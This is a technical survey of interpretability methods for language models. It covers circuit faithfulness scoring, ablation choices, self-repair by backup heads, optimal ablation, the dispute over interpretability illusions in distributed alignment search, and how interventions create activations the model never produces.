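| Factual recall (Meng and colleagues) | Layers | Clean prompt | Specific | Restore the circuit |
| Indirect objects | Heads | Mean | Specific | Ablate everything else |
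| Automated circuit discovery | Edges | Corrupted prompt | All | Ablate everything else |
| Python documentation | Heads | Clean prompt | All | Restore the circuit |
| Comparing years | Paths | Corrupted prompt | All | Ablate everything else |
| Athletes and their sports | Paths | Corrupted prompt | Specific | Ablate everything else |

Scores of 87% in two different rows are therefore not comparable. Miller and colleagues examined how much the choices matter by keeping the indirect object circuit fixed and changing the faithfulness test.

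| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score (originally 87%) |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Substantially higher; with specific token positions, the median is well over 100% |
| Use values from another prompt instead of the mean | Lower; statistically significant for heads but not for edges |
| Ablate at every token position | Consistently lower |
| Compute the mean from more prompts | Higher, and still rising as prompts are added |
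| Use only prompts where the repeated name comes first | Higher than where it comes second |
| Average the percentages for individual prompts | Substantially higher |

The result for edges is the hardest to reconcile with the original claim. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular tokens, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. Heads in the circuit could therefore still send information to each other along connections that the circuit does not contain. Ablating edges removes those connections and so tests the circuit they proposed. With edges ablated, the isolated circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does. The removed connections must therefore, on balance, weaken the preference for the right name, and a complete account would have to include them.

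The scores also varied widely between prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points. A circuit that matches the model well on average can therefore be far off on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases along with the average.

Miller and colleagues found the same sensitivity in two other published circuits. One of them helps Pythia 2.8B, an open model, recall whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. With mean ablation of the whole model, accuracy is roughly the 33% expected from guessing. When they took the replacement values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0%, and the circuit also scored 0%. The replacement values had added evidence for a wrong answer, which the circuit could not outweigh. The original study aimed to find where recall happens, not everything the model needs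 for the task, so the low score does not refute its claim.

### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues argue that these scores measure different things. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program instead of training. For each position in a string, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the position of each character, which is the same in every string. Replacing the edge's values with those from another string preserves this information, so the circuit doesn't need to include the edge, but zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit does need it.

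An earlier benchmark counted this edge as part of the correct circuit but tested three search methods that relied on values from other strings, so all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

For indirect object identification, the equivalent question is whether the circuit should include the components that detect that a name comes next. Mean ablation preserves this information because every prompt in the average is completed by a name, while zero ablation removes it. Miller and colleagues consider both methods reasonable as long as researchers specify the task. But they require that a circuit defined by edges be tested by ablating edges, and that a circuit defined at specific tokens be tested in a way that distinguishes between token positions.

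This is a good defence of the choice between zero and mean ablation, but it doesn't cover every change in the table. A researcher who averages over 100 prompts instead of 50 doesn't seem to be asking a different question about GPT-2. A score that depends on such a setting is partly a property of the test. The circuits in Mahale's comparison overlap little, which suggests that the problem affects finding circuits as well as scoring them.

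### Ratio of averages and average of ratios

The last change in the table concerns only arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and divided the circuit's average by the model's. One could instead compute a percentage for each prompt and average the percentages. The two methods can disagree sharply even on three prompts, as in this example with invented numbers.

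| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 280% |
| Average | 3.33 | 3.00 | 147% |

The ratio of the averages is 3.00 / 3.33, or 90%, while the average of the ratios is 147%. The circuit's logit difference is a fifth lower than the full model's on two prompts and higher on the third, where the full model gives the correct name only a slightly higher logit. The third prompt has little effect on the ratio of averages because its logit differences are small, but it counts as much as the others in the average of ratios, where its small denominator inflates the result.

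If the full model's logit difference on prompt 3 had been 0.01, the circuit would have scored 14,000% on that prompt. Small denominators like this are probably why Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. On the 0.7% of prompts where GPT-2 small gives the wrong name a higher logit, the denominator is negative, so a circuit that gives the right name a higher logit gets a negative score.

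The ratio of averages is more stable, but it hides differences between prompts. In the example, it is 90%, which does not describe the circuit's behaviour on any of the three prompts. The median of the individual ratios, 80%, is less sensitive to outliers, and reporting it with the spread would show that the circuit behaves differently on one prompt.

### When ablating a head shows little effect

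Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated all three name movers at once, expecting the task to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had begun to copy the right name. Wang and colleagues labelled eight of these heads backups, using an arbitrary 2% cutoff for effect size. The negative name movers also reduced the logit difference less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, began to increase it.

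These results conflict with the path patching results only if both methods measure the same thing. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the answer's score with all later components held fixed. Its ablation effect is how much the score changes when the head is removed and later components are recomputed. The table uses invented contributions to a logit difference to show how the two effects can differ.

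| Component | Before ablation | After ablating the name mover |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | +2.0 | 0 |
| Later head that opposes the name mover | −0.8 | 0 |
| Backup head | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Everything else | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| Total | +3.5 | +2.9 |

The name mover's direct effect is 2.0, but ablating it lowers the total by only 0.6. Both measurements are correct. The difference of 1.4, or 70% of the direct effect, arises because the opposing head stops subtracting 0.8 and the backup adds 0.6 more. Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect, which here is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4.

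This name mover would rank near the top by direct effect, but by ablation effect it might rank below heads that contribute much less and have no backup. Rushing and Nanda point out that it is unclear which number counts as the head's true effect. The direct effect is more relevant to explaining what produced the answer in a normal run, while the ablation effect is more useful for predicting the result of removing the head.

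### How much later components restore

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, ablated one layer at a time using values from other prompts, and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer did less damage than its direct effect alone would suggest, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers.

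Some of the compensation came from a later attention layer whose contribution grew, and the rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the score of the model's top answer but now lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backups might result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and compensated anyway, so dropout is not necessary for the effect, although it could still contribute to it in GPT-2.

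Rushing and Nanda extended the work from whole layers to single heads, and from narrow tasks to ordinary text. They ablated heads in models from several families, and their tests included a run over a million tokens on Pythia-1B. For many heads in later layers, the model repaired itself on average, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. On some tokens there was almost no self-repair, and on others the model did better without the head. So an average of 70% can't be used to correct the result for a particular head and prompt.

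### What causes the compensation

Part of it has nothing to do with backups. Just before producing its logits, GPT-2 rescales the residual stream with an operation called LayerNorm, which divides it by a number S proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains in the stream counts for more. If nothing else responds, Rushing and Nanda show that the logit changes by

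Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution, without any other head or MLP changing what it does.

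On tokens where a head had a large direct effect, LayerNorm made up for about 30% of that effect on average across many layers, a figure Rushing and Nanda treat as a rough indication. Zero ablation was particularly prone to this problem. For one head in Pythia-160M, it shrank the residual stream on every such token, while replacing the head's output with its output on other text did so on about 91% of them. Rushing and Nanda advise avoiding zero ablation or holding the LayerNorm scale fixed.

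Rushing and Nanda also traced compensation to individual neurons that partly cancel what an earlier head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but they differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

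Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. In their view, the components that seem to react to an ablation were opposing the ablated component all along, and removing it simply ends the opposition. A standard ablation cannot distinguish this from a backup that switches on, because it compares only two states. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the signal in steps, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through zero to its full opposite (λ = −1), and measured each later component's contribution E to the answer. A switch should do nothing until the signal falls below some threshold. Constant opposition should produce a straight line,

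E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the signal, and γ is negative if the component opposes it.

They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 81 downstream components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to results at three signal strengths also predicted the results at two intermediate strengths reasonably well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the law, and all seven opposed the signal.

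This is good evidence that much of what looks like repair is present before any ablation, but weaker evidence for a single mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because they promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, and three of the ten heads in GPT-2 did not fit. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that backup heads and suppressing heads in Pythia-410M respond differently. As the experimenters ablated ten retrieval heads one at a time, the backups contributed more and the suppression almost disappeared. But when they removed only the ablated heads' direct input to the later heads, the backups hardly responded, so the signal that activates them seems to take a less direct route.

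Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to LayerNorm, far less than the 30% in Rushing and Nanda's earlier work. The two figures are shares of different quantities, and the choice of metric may explain part of the gap. Rushing and Nanda measured the logit of the right answer, while Ahmad and colleagues measured a difference between the logits of right and wrong answers. Rescaling changes the difference less because it is smaller than the logit itself. In the example above, replacing the logit of 15 with a logit difference of 3.5 shrinks the first term from 0.30 to 0.07.

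There is also no agreed explanation of why models would learn to compensate. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that components occasionally break during training, which would reward redundancy. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers work by improving on the current guess, so if one head fails to copy a name, a later head corrects the omission. They support this with an experiment in which backup heads started copying names when given the input that the name movers normally receive. But they note that induction heads do not seem to have backups.

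### What self-repair means for finding circuits

Rushing and Nanda think circuit discovery can tolerate a lot of self-repair. The search only has to sort components into those in the circuit and those outside it, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Even a head that loses most of its measured effect to self-repair may therefore stay above the cutoff. Borderline components are more likely to be misclassified, because the amount of repair differs between them.

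The backup heads are much easier to miss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one alone. A randomly chosen backup from the eight that Wang and colleagues listed in 2022 ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time, not much better than chance. When the ranking instead used how much each head's importance grew after the three name movers were removed, the figure rose to 94%. A search that ablates components only one at a time will therefore tend to leave the backups out.

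### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a method for choosing the replacement value, which would settle at least one of the six choices. They first distinguish two kinds of damage, which they call deletion and spoofing. If an experimenter replaces a name mover's output with its value from a prompt about Anna and Paul, the model loses the information that the answer is "Mary" (deletion) and receives false information that the answer is "Anna" (spoofing). Only deletion reflects the head's importance, but an ordinary ablation measures both.

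Their solution is to replace the activation with the constant that does the least damage:

a\* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(model with the component set to a, full model)

Here L measures how far the ablated model's predictions move from the full model's, and the average is over prompts for the task. Because a\* is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about any particular one. No other replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt can do less damage on average, because a\* is the best constant and a random replacement is a mixture of constants. Li and Janson therefore attribute any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation to spoofing.

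By this measure, spoofing accounts for most of the damage that the usual ablations cause. For the median head or MLP on the indirect object task, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as substituting values from random other prompts, and 11% as much as zero ablation. It also ranked components similarly to patching from a matched prompt, with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation. Unlike patching, it does not require a matched prompt, which can be hard to construct for less artificial tasks.

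Li and Janson then scored the circuit of Wang and colleagues. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit they could find of the same size did 29% less damage. Under the other ablations, they found circuits with fewer edges that did 84–85% less. So the hand-built circuit is close to the best for its size only under optimal ablation. Li and Janson take this as support for optimal ablation because they think such a careful study probably found the important heads. Their argument relies on the circuit being right, so the result can't also be used as independent evidence for the circuit.

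They also corrupted the subject with a trained constant instead of noise in causal tracing on GPT-2 XL. With the constant, restoring a block of five attention layers at the last token of the prompt recovered up to 43% of the lost probability, compared with 20% under noise. Blocks centred on layers 15–23 recovered 1.7% on average, compared with 7% under noise. The important layers stood out more clearly with the constant, but this comparison covers attention near the output, not the disputed peak in the middle MLPs.

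Optimal ablation requires training constants for each task, and the best constants depend on which other components are ablated. The method therefore can't be used for automatic searches that test thousands of candidate circuits one edge at a time, or for edge attribution patching. Li and Janson also acknowledge that some spoofing may remain, since every possible value of a component might give the model false information.

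The method does not correct for self-repair either. It measures how well the model could have performed without the component, so the component gets no credit for any performance a backup can restore. If a backup fully replaced a name mover, the name mover's measured importance would be zero. The search for the least damaging constant could even select a value that activates the backups more strongly than the mean does.

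## The dispute over patching a learned direction

The experiments on facts and indirect objects mostly replaced the whole output of a head, an MLP or a layer. But a model may spread one piece of information over many neurons and use each of those neurons for several purposes. Distributed alignment search (DAS) allows for this by learning which direction in activation space to patch. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) and reported perfect scores on two tasks. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that DAS can find directions the model does not use, which they called an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues rejected that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024).

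### How DAS works

DAS tests a hypothesis written as a small program. In the main example of Geiger and colleagues, a network is given four objects, w, x, y and z. It should answer "true" if the pairs (w, x) and (y, z) both match or both don't, and "false" otherwise. The hypothesised program first computes whether w = x and whether y = z, then compares the two results. DAS searches for a place in the network that holds one of these intermediate results, such as whether w = x.

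1. The experimenter picks a base input, such as (A, B, C, D), and a source input, such as (E, E, F, G). Neither pair in the base matches, so its normal answer is "true".
2. The program supplies a training label. It runs on the base, but takes the value of "w = x" from the source. The first pair now counts as matching and the second still doesn't, so the label is "false".
3. The network processes both inputs, and the experimenter records its activations at one location, b for the base and s for the source.
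4. The experimenter replaces b with b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb) and lets the base run finish. The rows of R are perpendicular directions of length 1, and Rb and Rs give the positions of the two activations along them. The patch moves the base to the source's position along those directions and changes nothing else.
5. Gradient descent adjusts R to bring the network's output closer to the label, over many pairs of inputs. The network's own weights stay fixed.

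Geiger and colleagues describe step 4 equivalently as rotating the activation, swapping some of its coordinates and rotating it back. They score the result by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network gives the output the program predicts. On the equality task, DAS reached 100%, while a search through groups of individual neurons reached 60%.

A hypothesis can score perfectly and still identify the wrong variable. In a second experiment, the language model BERT judged whether one sentence implied another that differed by a single word. DAS found what looked like a representation of whether one word entails the other, again with 100% accuracy. But when Geiger and colleagues searched inside it, they could split it almost perfectly into representations of the two words. The model had stored the words, which the experimenters had interpreted as the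 relation between them. On the equality task, the same kind of search failed to split the representation into representations of the objects.

### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues raise a different problem. A patch works only if the value along the direction differs between the base and the source, and changing that value can affect the output. A learned direction can get these two properties from two unrelated parts of the network.

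Makelov and colleagues give the example of a network that copies its input, x. Its first weights are (1, 0, 1), so the hidden state is (x, 0, x). Its second weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The third unit carries the signal. The first unit also varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so they call it causally disconnected. The second unit could affect the output but is zero on every input, so they call it dormant.

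The table shows the effect of patching from a source of 5 into a base of 1.

| Patched | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last row follows from the formula in step 4. Scaled to length 1, the direction is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The source lies at 5/√2 along it and the base at 1/√2. Multiplying the gap of 4/√2 by the direction gives (2, 2, 0), and adding this to the base (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

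The same thing happens with any other two inputs, so (1, 1, 0) has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, the same as the third unit, and DAS doesn't favor either direction. But patching along (1, 1, 0) works only because it pushes the dormant unit to 2, a value it never takes on a real input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such activations divergent.

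Replacing the first two units completely has no effect, even though patching one direction within them gives the full effect. The complete replacement also patches the perpendicular direction (−1, 1, 0), which returns the second unit to zero.

### The same pattern in GPT-2 small

The hidden layer of an MLP can contain a similar combination. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden activations and multiplies them by an output matrix that returns 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer therefore have no effect on the rest of the model. These dimensions form the matrix's null space and correspond to the first unit in the toy network. The remaining dimensions, which do affect the rest of the model, form the row space.

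Makelov and colleagues tested this on the indirect object task. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the order of the names, and the name movers, which use that signal. But the original circuit study found no significant contribution from this MLP. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction for name order in the MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched these directions between prompts that differed only in which name came first, using names, objects, places and templates that were not in the training data.

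| Patched | Share of the logit difference removed | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part only | 13.9% | 0.4% |

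A share above 100% means that, on average, the model gives the wrong name the higher logit. Patching the direction in the MLP removed almost half of the logit difference, while patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. The null-space part cannot affect the output by itself, but most of the effect disappeared without it. The toy network would lead us to expect this, with the null-space part distinguishing the prompts and the row-space part changing the output.

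The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test. Makelov and colleagues had to approximate the null space, because later components together read every dimension of the residual stream. They defined the row space as only the 192 dimensions that the three name movers read. Two other findings also support this direction. It has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-inhibition heads were the only heads whose contribution along this direction depended on name order.

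Makelov and colleagues then gave the MLP random weights and trained DAS on its activations. The direction they found had an even larger effect than the original one, so the existence of such a direction depends little on what the MLP has learned. They explain that the MLP receives the name-order signal from the residual stream, and that even with random weights its hidden activations distinguish the two orders, including in the null space. Its output matrix can write in any direction of the residual stream, including the one that the name movers read. They therefore expect to find such directions in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, even if the MLP plays no part in the task.

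Makelov and colleagues propose checking a learned direction by removing its null-space part to see whether the effect survives, patching the whole component for comparison, and measuring how much the row-space part varies across real inputs. They recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything the model has computed at a token passes through it, and gathering evidence about which components write to the direction and read from it. Allowing more dimensions did not solve the problem. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP removed 62% of the logit difference, but the effect fell to 17% when they patched the null-space and row-space parts as separate directions.

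### The link to fact editing

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. For each of 40 pairs of facts, they trained a separate direction to make the model answer a prompt about one subject with the other's answer, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The patches had a strong effect, but it disappeared when they removed the null-space part of the direction or patched the whole MLP instead.

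Makelov and colleagues prove that for every patch along a direction in an MLP's hidden activations, some edit of ROME's form gives the same MLP output at the patched token. ROME adds a matrix abᵀ to the MLP's output weights W, which changes the output on a hidden activation h by (bᵀh)a. Patching h along a direction v, with values from a source s, changes the output by (vᵀs − vᵀh)Wv. Both changes are a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on the activation. This result may explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME could insert facts at layers where causal tracing did not locate them.

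Conversely, they approximated ROME's edits with interventions on a single direction, and the match was close in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the null-space part of those directions, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. A ROME edit could therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in an MLP that had never stored the fact. For Makelov and colleagues, the illusion is to infer from an edit's success that the MLP stored the fact. They don't see a flaw in editing itself, since an edit is supposed to change the model.

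### Wu and colleagues reject the definition

Wu and colleagues start by writing the null-space check as a formula:

illusion effect = result of patching along v − result of patching along the row-space part of v

The check marks the direction v as an illusion if patching along all of v works but patching along only its row-space part does much less. They apply this check to the third unit of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the correct answer. Its direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a null-space part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a row-space part (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5 along the full direction but only 1.8 along the row-space part, so the check also marks the direction that carries the signal as an illusion.

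The figure of 1.8 comes from patching the row-space part at its original length, which is less than 1. Makelov and colleagues rescale this part to length 1 before patching. Wu and colleagues do not, and they say in a footnote that rescaling would make the gap even larger. In this example rescaling removes the gap, because the output becomes 5 and the third unit passes. However, (1, 1, 0) also gives 5 and passes after rescaling, and without rescaling it gives 2.6, which looks better than the third unit's 1.8. Either way, the check cannot pick out the right direction here, partly because the toy network has only one output and therefore a one-dimensional row space. GPT-2's MLPs have 768 output dimensions, which gives the check more information.

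Their broader argument doesn't depend on that calculation. Earlier weights determine how activations vary from one input to another, while later weights determine which dimensions affect later computation. The variation need not avoid the dimensions that later weights ignore, so even a faithful representation will usually extend partly into the null space. Wu and colleagues note that patching a whole component also changes activations in the null space. They agree that directions like the one in the layer 8 MLP will be common, but see them as a fact about the geometry of representations that interpretability methods ought to reveal.

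They also describe the toy network's hidden state using the directions (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0) and the third unit, which contribute x, −x and x to the output, respectively. In this description, the network copies its input twice and cancels one of the copies, and patching (1, 1, 0) controls a real copy. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that, after a suitable rotation, (1, 1, 0) carries the signal in the toy network and the other two coordinates are disconnected and dormant.

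But they do not think the concession applies to GPT-2. An equivalent rotation there would have to mix an MLP's activations with those of other components, and a lot of earlier work suggests that attention heads and MLPs do different jobs. They also find it implausible that strong contributions would cancel almost exactly in every MLP between two communicating components. The result with random weights supports their view, since it shows that a patch can have this effect even when the MLP has learned nothing about names. They admit, though, that they have no general definition of a true mechanistic explanation that they could use to judge another explanation illusory.

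### The experiments they dispute

Wu and colleagues interpret an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find anything in the MLP. GPT-2 small answers about 91.6% of the unpatched prompts correctly, and their own studies routinely report accuracies much higher than 4.2%. They cite, for example, accuracies of around 85% from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which used a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to patch.

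They also object to measuring success by the share of the logit difference removed. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the logit difference but leaves the model's answer unchanged. The criticism is fair, but GPT-2 small starts much further from an even split. Its average logit difference on the test prompts was about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. Removing 46.7% would leave about 1.8, or odds of 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads carry the name-order signal, so we should not expect one component to flip the answer alone. The patch clearly affects the model, but a researcher who required a high interchange accuracy would not have concluded that this MLP represents name order.

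The objection to the fact experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction only has to support the rule "return the source's answer", which explains nothing interesting about how the model recalls facts, and that it would probably fail on other pairs. They say DAS needs many training examples and a separate test set. (The accuracies that Geiger and colleagues tabulated in 2023 were also for training data.) The criticism does not apply to the indirect object experiment, which used unseen names and templates. It also does not affect the algebra connecting patches to ROME, which edits one fact at a time too.

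Wu and colleagues obtained similar numbers in their own experiments on the indirect object task. A single direction for name order reached an accuracy of about 11% in the residual stream entering layer 8, 48% in the layer's attention output, 4% in its MLP, and 70% in the residual stream after the layer, so most of the signal seems to come from the attention heads. Leaving out heads 8.6 and 8.10 lowered accuracy most, which agrees with the published circuit, but those two heads together reached less than 20%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread over many heads.

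### What remains in dispute

Both groups found a useful direction in the residual stream and little sign that the layer 8 MLP normally carries name order. They also agree that a patch inside that MLP can change the output, and that other models will contain similar directions. They differ over whether to call this an illusion or a discovery about the model. Atticus Geiger, who co-invented DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the critique, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). That version's abstract attributes the illusions to "naïve approaches" to subspace interventions.

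Christopher Potts, who also co-wrote the reply, returned to the question in 2026. He considers the structure that DAS finds in these examples mathematically real and thinks the substantive disagreement is about whether it matters. If no input could ever activate a computational pathway, he would still call it real, but he grants that it may not be relevant. He compares such a pathway to an ability to sing opera that a person would have only under impossible cosmic circumstances. Potts thinks the best protection against spurious results is generally to require learned solutions to work on new cases. That requirement would not be enough here, because the effect of the MLP direction carried over to new names and templates.

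How much the dispute matters depends on the claim. Whether the pathway is normally dormant doesn't affect the claim that patching a direction makes GPT-2 small behave as if the names had appeared in the other order. It also doesn't matter to someone who wants to control a model's output. But a successful patch isn't enough evidence that the model uses the direction on ordinary prompts.

Claims are most at risk when a study runs DAS on many components and treats every location with an effect as a place where the model represents the variable. Patching a whole MLP is much less risky because it inserts hidden activations that the MLP produced on a real input, and the output matrix discards their null-space part. Directions in the residual stream are safer than directions inside an MLP because information from earlier components can't bypass the patch at that token, but researchers still need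 separate evidence that later components use those directions.

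## Interventions that create activations the model never produces

The DAS direction in GPT-2's layer 8 MLP worked partly by creating activations that real prompts do not produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Satchel Grant and colleagues, reports that several popular interventions push activations outside the distribution a model produces on real inputs. (Christopher Potts, who defended DAS in the dispute above, is a co-author.) Some of these activations are harmless, but others let an experiment confirm a hypothesis for the wrong reason. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell the two apart.

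### Swapping one coordinate

Suppose a component has two neurons, and its natural activations for some class of inputs all lie within a circle of radius r around the origin. One prompt gives the activation (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). If an experimenter runs the second prompt but patches in the first neuron's value from the first prompt, the activation becomes (r, r). Its distance from the origin is √(r² + r²) = r√2, about 41% farther than the natural activations can reach. Each neuron takes its value on real inputs, but the two values never occur together.

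Any two activations on the circle allow two such swaps, one in each direction, and unless both results fall exactly on the circle, one falls outside it. Grant and colleagues prove more generally that coordinate patching is certain to stay within the set of natural activations only if that set contains every combination of the values its coordinates can take. Among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only a box aligned with the axes has this property. If two neurons are correlated, their natural activations will probably not fill such a box.

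The proof does not apply to replacing a component's whole activation, although the rest of the model is then still processing a different prompt.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost surely produces an activation that no prompt produces. A model with a limited context length can read only finitely many prompts, so its natural activations are separate points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one of them will almost never land exactly on another. This holds for the usual steering vector, the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts. Someone could construct a vector that lands on another prompt's activation, but the two runs would almost surely diverge at the next token.

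The theorem is about exact equality, so it would count an activation as unreachable even if it were only a billionth away from a natural one. Mishra and colleagues therefore searched for matching prompts in three open models. They used an algorithm that recovers prompts from activations, and they also tried prompts filled with many examples. Neither method came close to the steered activations. The searches could not cover every prompt, but they suggest that the gap is not negligible.

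### How far common methods move activations

Grant and colleagues measured the divergence that three methods cause in language models.

| Method | What it does to the activation | Where they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching | Adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions | Llama 3 8B Instruct, averaged over all layers |
| Sparse autoencoder reconstruction | Replaces it with an approximation | Llama 3 8B Instruct, layer 25 |
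| Boundless DAS | Patches a learned subspace whose size is also learned | A 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama |

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each direction will correspond to an understandable concept. Because the SAE can use only a few directions at a time, the activation it rebuilds differs slightly from the original.

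The main measure was the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the activations in one set must move to match those in the other. If the natural values of a single neuron are 0 and 2 and the patched values are 1 and 5, the shortest way to match them is to move 0 to 1 and 2 to 5, for a distance of (1 + 3)/2 = 2. As a baseline, Grant and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of natural activations. For all three methods, the distance between natural and patched activations was greater than this baseline.

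They stress that divergent activations do not by themselves make the methods invalid or their conclusions wrong. Mean-difference patching and DAS can produce such activations and still change the model's behaviour as predicted.

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared SAE reconstructions with real activations using the Fréchet distance, which measures how much two samples differ in their averages and spreads. In a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the distance between SAE reconstructions and real activations was 1.99, compared with 0.22 between two samples of real activations.

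Other interventions stay much closer to the model's natural activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies how models arrive at the confidence they state in words. In Gemma 3, steering, patching and noising produced activations with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and 0.91 to 1.10 times their length. The paper describes both measures as well within natural variation. That holds for the lengths, but the natural range for cosine similarity was 0.997 to 1.000, so a value just above 0.99 would fall outside it.

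The study's control is more convincing than these thresholds. Interventions at the next token position moved activations about as far as those at the position of interest, but had a markedly different effect on stated confidence. General disruption would probably have had an effect at both positions. The control does not rule out an unnatural pathway that starts only at the position of interest.

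### When divergence is harmless

The clearest harmless case is an activation change in the null space of the next weight matrix, which leaves that matrix's output unchanged.

Grant and colleagues extend this idea from one matrix to any later computation ψ, which can be the entire rest of the model. The behavioural null space is the set of changes v for which

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every natural activation x under consideration

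A change can belong to this set even if later layers respond to it. For example, suppose a model stores two quantities, a and b, and later layers only use the sign of b. On natural inputs, b is 3 when a is high and 1 when a is low. Patching b from an input where a is low into one where a is high gives a high a with b = 1, which never happens naturally. Because b is still positive, the output stays the same.

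Whether a change is harmless also depends on the claim. A change that cancels out before the output doesn't undermine a claim about the model's answer, but it could mislead someone studying a layer in between. A researcher might also patch the behavioural null space on purpose, to confirm that it has no effect.

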